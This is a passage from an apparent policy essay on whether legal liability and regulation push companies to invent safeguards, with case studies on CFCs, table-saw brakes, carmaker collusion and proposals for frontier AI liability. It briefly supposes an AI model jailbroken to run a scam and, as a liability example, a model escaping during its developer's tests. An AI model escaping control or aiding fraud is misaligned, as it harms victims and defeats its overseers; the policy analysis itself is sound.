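No commercial substitute for CFCs existed in 1986, but Du Pont, a leading CFC manufacturer, already owned patents on several promising ones and may have seen the phase-out as a chance to gain market share. The carmakers of 1970 had no such reason to welcome a rule, so the treaty is weaker evidence that the law can force an unwilling industry to invent.

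But the United States decided to sign before the substitutes looked cheap. The cost analysis that most influenced its decision dated from 1986 and turned out too high, and a more accurate one followed in 1988. For cooling and foam, the legal demand therefore came before affordable substitutes, although the chemistry was already known. Companies worked hard on alternatives during those two years because they could see a rule coming, so a credible threat of regulation may achieve much of what a regulation does.

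### Whether rules turn out cheaper than expected

If legal demands make safeguards cheaper, official forecasts of a rule's cost should usually be too high. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared such forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the 28 rules and too low for 3.

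Advocates of strict rules often cite results like this, but a rule can also cost less than expected because it achieves less. American steelmakers spent far less than predicted on a 1976 rule about coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not comply with it. When Harrington and his co-authors compared predicted and actual costs per unit of pollution or risk removed, they found that forecasts by the EPA and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) were too low about as often as they were too high.

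Cost forecasts were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. A company that can sell its spare permits profits from every cheap reduction it finds, even after it has met its own legal limit. For sulphur dioxide from power stations, industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton, but permits were selling for about $150 in the late 1990s. Part of that difference came from railway deregulation and other outside changes, which would have removed about two million tons of emissions without the rule.

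The 1999 version of the study also warns that a rule did not necessarily cause a cheaper technique that appeared after it. Delay also complicates the comparison between predicted and actual costs. If opponents predict ruin and win a postponement, and engineers use the time to find a cheaper method, the prediction looks absurd, even though it might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

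Car regulation fits the popular story even less well. Chen and colleagues cite an EPA comparison in which the agency's forecasts were within about 20% of actual costs, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. They think regulators' forecasts were typically too low. More recent statistical work found that official forecasts are often badly wrong in either direction, but could not rule out that they are right on average. A regulator has good reason to discount an industry's warnings, but not to assume that costs will fall below its own estimate once the rule is in force.

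Sometimes a legal demand does not produce the technology regulators expected. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead in the late 1970s, it expected factories and smelters to clean their air with engineering controls, including new smelting processes. The only American smelter to use one of those processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. The rule did force companies to act, but they relied mostly on respirators, which they already had. The respirators protected workers, though the air in many plants stayed heavily contaminated for years.

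### Weil's case for strict liability

A standard like the one in the Clean Air Act needs a number and an agreed way to measure it. Exhaust limits were set in grams per mile and checked with an official test. Regulators have no comparable measure of how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so they would find it hard to write a forcing standard even if they had the power. Gabriel Weil's proposal avoids this difficulty because a court would only have to measure harm that had already happened.

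Weil's objection to negligence, that victims must name a precaution the developer left out, matters most when the developer has taken all the established ones. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a developer does all the standard testing and someone still jailbreaks its model to run a huge internet scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold. Courts ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road. Weil expects them to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained or released a model at all.

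Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities that courts already consider abnormally dangerous and subject to strict liability.

Strict liability would increase the reward for inventing a safeguard. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and nobody knows how to prevent it. The expected harm is $20 million a year. Under negligence, on Weil's reading, the developer pays none of this and gains nothing by looking for a remedy. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the full amount. A new safeguard that removed the risk and cost $5 million a year to run would save the developer $15 million a year, which would justify substantial spending on research to find one.

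Weil admits that companies would still do too little of this research, because competitors can use the results. If five developers ran models with the same risk, the safeguard would save them a total of $75 million a year, but the developer that paid for the research would save only $15 million. Weil therefore also wants prizes and public money for safety research.

Strict liability lets a developer release a model without an adequate safeguard and makes the developer pay if the model causes harm. This leaves the decision to the people who know the model best. But Weil thinks the responsible choice may be to hold a dangerous model back until safeguards improve, even if the company has adopted every best practice. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can already lead to that result, so the two disagree mostly about how courts would be willing to rule.

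A duty to withhold a model may be easier to enforce than the exhaust limits were. Nobody believed that the EPA would close the car industry, but a developer that holds back a new model can keep selling its old ones, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. This makes the threat of enforcement more believable, though it would become less so if every new model from every company failed the same test.

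Critics of strict liability worry about lost benefits. Weil replies that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the damages through higher prices, and development would continue at roughly the same pace. This argument holds only if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. It doesn't fully answer Ramakrishnan's point about people who benefit without paying, since a model could benefit society overall and still lose money once its developer had to pay for every injury.

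Strict liability also deters companies less when the damages would exceed what they own. Weil proposes adding punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents that show something much worse could have happened. An extra $10 billion for each near miss would cover the risk of a $10 trillion disaster if near misses were a thousand times as common as the disaster, but if they were only ten times as common, the extra payment would have to be $1 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of the large one. Weil accepts that when near misses are likely to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

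The political objection is that legislatures tend to protect industries from this sort of liability. In 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, and since 1957 it has capped what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Weil attributes both mainly to politics and thinks AI is different. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are already working on safeguards that separate good uses from bad. Regulators also knew how to make nuclear plants safe by prescribing rules, but they don't know how to do that for frontier AI.

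These reasons why Congress ought to treat AI differently are not evidence that it will. Courts could adopt strict liability without waiting for legislation, but a legislature could overrule them, as Washington State's legislature tried to do after the glaucoma case. A state that acted alone might also drive developers elsewhere. Weil points out that a company abroad would still be liable for injuries in a country with strict rules, but concedes that victims might struggle to collect if the company had few assets there.

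## The view that cost is seldom the obstacle, and the case of the table saw

People who doubt that cost holds standards down focus more on safeguards that already work well but stay optional for decades than on those that forcing standards and strict liability push companies to develop. Their best-documented American example is a brake that stops a table saw when the blade touches a finger. Stephen Gass invented it in 1999, and his company asked for a federal rule in 2003. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, proposed one in 2017 and again in 2023, then abandoned it in 2025.

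A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. Gass, a patent lawyer and hobby woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented SawStop, a device that puts an electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes, and the device slams a block of aluminium into the blade, which drops below the table. Adams reports in *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* that the blade stops in under five milliseconds. The user usually gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

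The brake has some drawbacks. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* explains that the brake tends to destroy the blade, and that replacing the blade and brake cartridge takes about 15 minutes. Wet wood can set it off. It also doesn't prevent kickback, in which the saw throws the wood back at the user. But it works. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) cites SawStop's own records of more than 7,000 activations, none of which ended in a severe injury.

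### The licence offer

Gass first tried to license the brake to the large toolmakers. He showed them a prototype in August 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8% of the wholesale price. Judge Agee (2015), in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc*, recounted the negotiations as SawStop described them in its lawsuit. Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to pay 3% at first and 5–8% later, but stopped replying after SawStop asked it to correct a small ambiguity in the contract. Black & Decker offered 1% if SawStop accepted liability for various risks. All the talks had collapsed by June 2002.

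The royalty, 8% of the wholesale price, would have come to less than $15 on a saw that sold for $179. But toolmakers would also have had to redesign their saws around a device that nobody had yet tested in the market. SawStop itself thought it might take until 2008 to fit the brake to every table saw.

SawStop then tried to make the brake compulsory. In December 2002 Gass asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that writes safety standards, to require it on all table saws, but the panel in charge refused. On 15 April 2003 Gass and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC. Gass later gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators to try to get a state law passed, but that effort also failed. SawStop began making its own saws in 2004, and they sold well to schools, professionals and amateurs who could afford them.

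### The jury in Osorio v. One World Technologies

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer, was cutting wood on a small Ryobi saw when his left hand slipped into the blade. His employer had bought the saw for $179. Osorio sued, and in 2010 a jury found the design defective and awarded him $1.5 million. The jurors thought Osorio was 35% to blame, but this didn't reduce the award because he had won on a warranty claim as well as in negligence.

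Gass testified that the brake would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw, which could have raised the price of Osorio's saw by up to 84%. Ryobi appealed, arguing that the plaintiff had to present a safer design that took account of this saw's low price and light weight. Torruella (2011) rejected the argument in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, because under Massachusetts law cost was only one of several factors for the jury to balance. This rule is easier on plaintiffs than the one in states that require a reasonable alternative design, and it let the jury find the saw defective for lacking the brake, despite the effect on its price.

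The verdict doesn't seem to have changed the industry much. By 2023 the CPSC knew of 23 companies that supplied table saws to Americans, and only three had ever sold one with this kind of brake. The toolmakers' trade association, the Power Tool Institute, had estimated that redesigning and retooling would cost each manufacturer $2–10 million. Gass put SawStop's own tooling costs at about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first small one. If the association was right, a company that expected to lose only an occasional case like Osorio's might have found it cheaper to pay the damages.

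### The alleged agreement not to adopt the brake

During the Osorio trial, David Peot, a former Ryobi engineer, testified that the industry had colluded against SawStop through a secret vote at the Power Tool Institute's annual meeting in 2001. In February 2014 SawStop sued nearly two dozen companies under antitrust law, alleging that the manufacturers had first decided that all or none of them would adopt the brake, and had then chosen none.

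The alleged motive was fear of lawsuits. If one company sold saws with the brake, anyone injured by another company's saw could cite those saws as proof that a safer design was feasible. Judge Hand had reasoned similarly about the tug owners who had bought radios. SawStop's vice-president, David Fanning, described a talk that a Black & Decker representative gave to defence lawyers in 2001. Fanning took its message to be that if nobody adopted the brake, manufacturers could cite that in court as evidence that it wasn't viable.

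A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014. The next year the appeals court revived the boycott claim against some of the manufacturers, because SawStop had described a plausible agreement in detail. Agee warned that the claim might still fail. The court did not revive SawStop's claims that manufacturers had rigged the private safety standards.

SawStop finally lost in 2018 because it had sued too late. The law allowed four years to sue, and Agee (2018), in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, concluded that SawStop had known enough to do so by 2003 at the latest. In 2004, Gass told a newspaper that saw makers were colluding.

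No court ever decided whether there was a boycott. Peot's testimony is real evidence for one. But Agee described the 2001 vote as an agreement to pool test data and develop a rival finger-sensing system, even though he had to take the facts in the light most favourable to SawStop. Such an agreement could have an innocent explanation. The manufacturers also had ordinary doubts about the brake's cost and reliability. Fear of lawsuits could have influenced them without any agreement, since each company could see for itself that adopting the brake would help plaintiffs.

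### The CPSC's estimates

On 5 October 2011, the day the appeals court upheld Osorio's verdict, the CPSC voted 5–0 to begin work on a rule (Torts Today, 2011). The vote came more than eight years after the petition, and the CPSC did not issue its first full proposal until 2017. It then expected a rule to prevent or reduce 54,800 injuries a year, with net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion. Only about 66 of the 437 comments it received were in favour.

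In October 2023 the commissioners voted 3–1 to publish a revised proposal. In the proposed test, a probe representing a finger would move towards the blade at one metre per second, and the saw would have to cut no more than 3.5 mm into it. Manufacturers could choose how to meet this limit. The CPSC now estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce 49,176 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 to $2.32 billion.

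Both 2023 estimates are somewhat generous. The first is the CPSC's estimate of all blade injuries treated in the United States in 2017, so it assumes that the rule would help in every case. The rule would also have covered only new saws, and old ones last 10 to 24 years. In its cost comparison, the CPSC said it assumed the brake would remove 90% of the cost of injuries, but its final table seems to use 100%. Correcting this still gives large net benefits, of about $1.1 to $2.1 billion.

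The CPSC's figures for a single saw show what the difficulty was. The benefits below use the 90% assumption. The costs include redesign, materials, replacement cartridges, and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw.

| Type of saw | Price in 2023 | Injury costs avoided over the saw's life | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (small and portable) | $129–$1,499 | $3,153 | $338–$1,210 |
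| Contractor | $599–$2,000 | $5,175 | $531–$1,376 |
| Cabinet (large and stationary) | $1,399–$5,000 | $11,579 | $576–$1,276 |

The rule passes a cost–benefit test for every type of table saw. But bench saws made up about 79% of sales, and the CPSC expected their retail prices to rise by $285 to $700. The cheapest would more than double in price, to $400 or more. The additional parts cost only $58 to $74, and much of the rest of the increase was for redesigning and strengthening small saws to withstand the blade's sudden stop. The CPSC expected annual sales of table saws to fall by 17–50%. It expected the added cost to fall after about five years, as manufacturers improved the technology.

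### Who owned the brake

A manufacturer could comply by licensing SawStop's brake or developing its own system, as Bosch had already done. Bosch's REAXX saw used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. In the CPSC's tests, it limited the cut about as well as SawStop's saw did, and it was cheaper to run because the blade survived and each $100 cartridge worked twice. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which decided in January 2017 that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents and barred it from importing the saw. When the CPSC published its first proposal four months later, it had lost its best evidence that buyers would have a choice.

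By 2023 another company, Felder, offered a system that used magnets to pull the blade down before it touched the skin, but only on a saw that cost more than $25,000. Makers of cheap saws would probably have needed a licence from SawStop, and the CPSC had no power to make it grant one or to limit what it charged. One objector, quoted in Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*, warned that SawStop could then "demand any license terms it wants". Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, reports that several companies alleged to the CPSC that SawStop had already refused them licences.

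On 28 February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to give the public one important patent, the 840 patent, on the day a rule took effect, which would have been three years after the CPSC finished the rule. In May SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. Two of the commissioners responded in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (Feldman and Dziak, 2024), pointing out that SawStop owned more than a hundred patents. Its chief executive had told the CPSC that "we are not a gatekeeper", but when the commissioners gave him another chance to commit to licensing the rest, he called the topic "moot". The commissioners had good reason to distrust the pledge. SawStop could have answered most of their objection by promising to license all the relevant patents on reasonable terms.

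### The withdrawal

Peter Feldman became acting chairman of the CPSC in January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That August the agency announced in its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) that it was dropping the table-saw proposal and several others. It complained in general terms of unnecessary costs, reduced competition and "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (a German company had bought SawStop). In the formal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CPSC said only that it no longer intended to issue a final rule. In January 2026 the agency was more specific, listing among its achievements that the withdrawal had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly" (CPSC, 2026).

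Consumer groups were furious about the decision. Daniel Greene of the National Consumers League said in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* that it was grounded "in politics and cruelty" and that the CPSC had chosen more amputations. When the Federal Trade Commission also called for an end to the proposal, the League's chief executive, Sally Greenberg, replied that the proposal was technology-neutral.

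The CPSC said in its January statement that the rule would have required "a single patented" technology, but the proposal allowed any device that passed the test, so Greenberg was right about the text. Feldman was closer to the truth about the market for cheap saws, where no rival to SawStop was on sale. He had made the monopoly argument in 2024, before he took charge, so it was not a pretext he invented later. But the change of administration mattered because it gave him control of an unfinished rule. The administration could withdraw the table-saw proposal with a short notice, whereas it has had to invite public comment to delay the automatic-braking rule for cars, which was already final. The table-saw rule might have been much harder to undo if the CPSC had moved faster at any time in the previous twenty-two years.

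### Whether the brake was simply too expensive

Defenders of the idea that legal duties follow when safeguards become cheap can reply that the saw brake was never cheap. Nearly $400 for airbags was a small part of the price of a car, but a similar sum would have roughly quadrupled the price of the cheapest table saw. SawStop's cheapest model cost $900. Many of the woodworkers who wrote to the CPSC were glad the brake existed, and some owned one, but they wanted to remain free to buy a saw without it.

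The CPSC's estimate of the benefits is also open to doubt. About 69% of the injury costs were for pain and suffering, which the agency estimated from jury awards. If the same share applies to bench saws, leaving out pain and suffering reduces the benefit from $3,153 to about $980 per saw, which is less than the highest estimate of the cost. Ignoring the pain of losing a finger would be strange, but the result depends heavily on how one values that pain. The figures are also averages, and someone who uses a $129 saw twice a year gains much less from the brake than a carpenter who uses one all day. The CPSC had no data on how many cuts people make.

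Better blade guards might have prevented many of the injuries for less money. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required a guard with removable parts. In a study of injuries in 2017, the CPSC found that saws without the new guard were about seven times as likely to injure someone. The agency conceded that if the guards worked that well, the case for the brake would be much weaker, and its costs might exceed its benefits. But blade injuries treated in emergency rooms stayed at about 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2021, while the new guards spread through the market. People often take the guard off to see the blade or make certain cuts. The flat trend is probably better evidence than the study, because people who bought the newer saws may have been more careful.

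Cost was a serious obstacle for the cheapest saws, so sceptics overstate their case if they treat the brake as an affordable precaution that regulators merely neglected. But cost doesn't explain why the CPSC didn't require the brake on cabinet saws. Even on the highest estimates, the brake would have cost much less than most of these saws, and the benefit was at least nine times the cost. The CPSC could have required it on cabinet saws alone, but didn't include this among the alternatives it listed in 2023. One reason may be that cabinet saws caused only about 9% of the injuries.

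Patents also helped to keep the price high. SawStop used its patents to keep a rival Bosch system, which was cheaper to run, out of the country. Suppose engineers had found a way to add the brake to a bench saw for $30. If manufacturers could use the method freely, the complaint about doubling the price would have disappeared. But if SawStop had owned the method, a rule requiring the brake would have let the company charge far more than $30 for a licence, and Feldman's objection would have been just as strong.

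## The view that such standards discourage firms from finding safeguards

SawStop wanted regulators to require its brake because it owned the patents and expected to make money from the rule. But when a company discovers a safeguard it can't sell, the discovery may only add to its legal duties. Economists call this a ratchet. Doing well this year raises next year's target, so anyone who foresees the increase has a reason to hold back.

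### The ratchet problem

Suppose five AI developers compete, and none of them owes anything for a certain kind of misuse because nobody knows an affordable way to prevent it. One developer then finds a classifier that costs $10 million a year to run and would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm to strangers. Society would gain $40 million a year if the developer used it, but the developer's gain or loss depends on what courts, regulators, customers and rivals do.

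| What happens after the discovery | Effect on the discoverer's yearly profit |
|---|---|
| It keeps the classifier secret | None |
| It alone has to use the classifier | −$10 million |
| All five have to use it, and customers cover the cost | None |
| All five have to use it, customers pay nothing extra, and each rival pays the discoverer a $5 million licence fee | +$10 million |

The table leaves out the cost of the research. A developer that expected any of the first three outcomes would expect to lose that money, so it would have no financial reason to start looking for a safeguard.

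In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) calls it well known that firms can gain by suppressing innovation so that the regulator sets a laxer standard. They can do so because a regulator often can't commit to a standard in advance. If it could promise to keep the standard the same whatever firms discovered, they would gain nothing by hiding a discovery. The 1970 exhaust law came close to such a promise, since Congress fixed the 90% cut before anyone knew how to achieve it. But the law also allowed a year's delay if the technology wasn't ready, which gave carmakers some reason to develop it more slowly.

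Puller also explores an opposite incentive in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. If the discoverer can run its classifier for $10 million but its rivals would have to spend $30 million for the same protection, a duty on everyone gives the discoverer a $20 million advantage, so it might publish the result and lobby for the rule. This could well happen in AI, because only a few companies train frontier models. Strict liability would also reverse the disincentive, since a developer that had to pay for all the harm would save $40 million a year by using the classifier.

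### Two agreements among carmakers

A company that hides a safeguard risks having a rival find the same one and advertise it. Companies can remove that risk by agreeing to hold back together, and governments have twice accused large carmakers of doing so.

Time magazine reported that the American government's 1969 suit over pollution controls focused on the "blow-by", a connection that sends unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed the device, which cost the buyer $5–10. All cars had it from the 1963 models onward, but the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers could have installed it a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that they changed course only because companies outside the industry had developed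 similar devices.

The carmakers had shared patents on pollution controls under a 1955 agreement. Sharing can spread a good device quickly, but an inventor that lets its rivals use a device for free collects no fees from them, which rules out the most profitable outcome in the table. The government said the companies had also used the agreement to limit what they paid outsiders for patents.

The carmakers denied the charges. Chrysler said that such charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. This was a fair point, since federal officials had encouraged the companies to cooperate. A grand jury had already spent eighteen months on the evidence without indicting anyone. The two sides settled after eight months of talks. States and cities objected because they wanted a trial, or at least an admission of liability, to help them claim triple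 damages of their own. Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement anyway in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), noting that the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory" and might fail.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that the defendants accept without admitting anything. It barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The ban on a united front matters most for the ratchet, because a regulator learns what is possible partly from companies that disagree with one another. If they all give the same answer, the regulator has little basis for setting a standard. The court loosened the decree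 in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed joint statements and joint research. It kept the ban on agreements to delay installing devices, but the whole order was to expire after five years.

The European case ended with a finding against the companies. Many diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which breaks down nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets the car use more AdBlue between refills but takes up boot space. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks that would last 10,000 km. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use, and the coordination lasted until October 2014.

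Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required" and had colluded to limit its use (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2021), the Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel.

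Neither case proves that the carmakers feared a stricter standard. No court tested the American allegations. In Europe, the companies may have wanted only to avoid competing on cleaner exhaust, which would have reduced boot space, and the Commission found only that their conduct was capable of limiting technical development, not that the cars would otherwise have been cleaner. But a company that is sure its rivals will hold back does not need an agreement with them. If carmakers did make these agreements, competition was probably pushing them towards better safeguards, as it would have pushed saw makers if the alleged table-saw boycott was real.

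### Liability as a reason not to look for risks

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law for AI, thinks the threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Discovering a safeguard gives plaintiffs evidence about the cost of a precaution, and testing a model gives them evidence about the probability of harm. A developer may have more to fear from the tests, because experts' estimates of that probability differ widely.

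If a developer's tests reveal that its model can help someone make a poison gas, plaintiffs can use the results to argue that the model contributed to an attack and that the company knew it might. In the Raine lawsuit, for example, the parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages. They would have had less to cite if OpenAI had not run that software. If jurors think a company ignored a known danger, they can add punitive damages to the compensation. But the company can also cite its tests as proof of care, which gives it some reason to run them.

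Makers of toxic chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable requirements for AI, although society depends on a few developers to discover what their models might do. He argues from incentives and from experience with other industries, so it is not yet clear how far AI companies behave this way.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused their injury, and the company would have even more reason not to create evidence of that. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the company runs the model as an online service, it can keep logs of how people use it, but if it publishes the weights, the victims of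 a later cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights is riskier, yet it protects the company from lawsuits. Under negligence law, a jury might at least find that decision careless.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that lawsuits can't be the main defence against them. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give officials or independent firms the power to check that they have done so before anyone gets hurt.

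This would work better for risks than for safeguards. An inspector can find out whether a company tested its model for help with weapons, but it's much harder to tell whether the company stopped looking for a cheaper classifier.

### When the minimum becomes a ceiling

The diesel carmakers agreed to treat a legal minimum as a maximum, but companies can reach the same result without an agreement. Once every developer runs the same cheap classifier and courts accept it as reasonable care, a developer that pays for something better may get no extra legal protection. Hand's formula still applies in theory to each further precaution, but a company that stops at the classifier can argue that it did what everybody does. Under a professional standard like the one for doctors, that would usually be enough. Claybrook had a similar worry about the stability-control rule.

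Weak rules can even make a product less safe than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that build a product in turn. A general developer makes a basic AI model with some level of safety and performance. A specialist, such as a hospital software company, then adapts it and can improve both. The two companies share the revenue. Before either acts, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both.

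A simple example that leaves out performance shows how the rule can backfire. Each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company $(x²/20) million, so each further point costs more than the last.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |
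| Finished product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Basic model must reach 10 and finished product 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $5 million | $5 million |

Without a rule, each company stops at 5 points, because it would pay the full cost of a sixth point and get only half the revenue it brings in. If a rule requires the specialist to deliver at least 8 points, the developer can contribute nothing, since the specialist has to make up the difference, and total safety falls from 10 to 8. With strong enough rules on both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did before.

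Laufer and his co-authors prove that some weak rule on specialists backfires whenever costs follow this kind of quadratic formula and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Such a rule backfires only if the minimum it sets is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. In the model, a rule on the general developer alone never backfires.

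The result assumes that the developer moves first and knows the rule, that the regulator enforces it strictly, and that a single number describes safety. It also assumes that the specialist's work only adds to that number, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a real model can weaken its safeguards. Most importantly, it assumes that safer products bring in more money. That is plausible for a hospital system that must not harm patients, but much less so for a weapons classifier, which mainly protects strangers. If customers paid nothing for safety, both companies in the example would add none without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce safety and a strong one couldn't raise both companies' profits. The model also leaves out the discovery of new safeguards. It does give a reason to put the main duty on frontier developers, who are also the only ones able to attach a probe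 to a model that other businesses rent.

### Duties to disclose and research by outsiders

The most direct response to secrecy is to require disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) predicts that disclosure, with independent checks, would benefit careful companies, because they could prove that they follow best practice and might reduce their exposure to lawsuits. Ramakrishnan expects disclosure to increase that exposure. Both could be right about different companies, since the effect could depend on what a company's tests find.

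A duty to disclose what a company knows also gives it a reason not to investigate, unless investigation is required too. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to look for the harm they cause or don't hire independent investigators. He also suggests penalties for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer was using, if it would plausibly have prevented a catastrophe. These penalties would help a company that discovers a safeguard, because its rivals would face pressure to adopt it too. But they would also give the rivals a stronger reason to agree beforehand that nobody should be the first to adopt a new safeguard. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the incentives that liability creates.

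*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes lower penalties, or even immunity, for companies that find violations through systematic audits, report them promptly and fix them. Such an offer can be a strong incentive, as Daimler's escape from the diesel fine shows. But a company that discovers an affordable safeguard hasn't violated anything, so the offer does more to reveal hidden risks than to stop such discoveries from leading to stricter standards.

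Outside researchers don't share this reason to avoid finding safeguards, since they have no models on which they would have to install them. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour that would legally protect independent testers of AI models, as one already does for security testers. Access to the models is the larger problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that decide what outsiders may test, how long they get and what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but disputes about publishing the findings have already begun.

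Evidence law offers a narrower protection. American federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless. A developer can therefore add a classifier after an attack without giving victims evidence that it was careless. But plaintiffs may still mention the improvement if the company claims that it wasn't feasible. The rule also doesn't protect a company that discovers a safeguard, leaves it out and then has an accident, which is the situation the ratchet creates.

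### Liability protection for certified developers

Ball (2025) goes further in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposing to protect developers from lawsuits in return for meeting a higher standard. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would not be liable under tort law when a user misused its model to hurt someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if, for example, a model escaped during the company's own tests.

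Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay when criminals use it for fraud. He also thinks judges and juries with no expertise would write unpredictable rules, and cites estimates that victims receive only about half the money that tort suits produce. The telephone comparison is weaker for misuse that a company can cheaply detect. Anthropic's probe checks every conversation, while phone companies don't listen to every call for signs of fraud.

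The protection would weaken the ratchet in one respect, because a certified developer could publish a new safeguard without helping the next victim of misuse to sue it, unless it had been grossly negligent. The private body could then require the safeguard of all its members, so the discoverer wouldn't bear the cost alone. But in the poison gas example, the victims would probably have no claim against a certified developer that had left out a 1% classifier, so the classifier's low price would matter only if the private body took it into account.

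Critics can object that this would freeze the standard. A certified developer gets no further legal reward for improving until its certifier demands more, and a certifier that demands more may lose customers to a cheaper one. Ball anticipates such a race to the bottom. If a lax certifier's client caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and all its other clients would lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use. With so few frontier developers, one revocation could expose much of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Judge Leventhal was sure that the EPA would never shut down the car industry, and developers might be just as sure that the commission would hesitate to revoke a licence.

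California passed a law in September 2026 to designate independent verifiers, but developers don't have to use them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that one-off checks become outdated as AI systems change. They want each finding to apply only to a particular version in a particular setting, with monitoring after release. That would prevent a certificate from remaining valid after the model changes, but it wouldn't make the certifier demand a better classifier when one becomes available.

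One of Ball's own variations might do more. It would limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, the law would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Leaving out a cheap safeguard would then count against the developer in court again. This would give the developer a reason to do more than its certificate requires, except where a disaster would be too large for it to pay for.

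## Whether current AI laws tie duties to available safeguards

Ball's certificates are only a proposal, but by December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress had proposed several more. In Europe, a much better weapons classifier that cost almost nothing to run would generally change developers' legal duties without new legislation, but in the United States it generally would not, except through the ordinary law of negligence, which applies to AI developers as it did to tug owners.

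### Europe's "state of the art"

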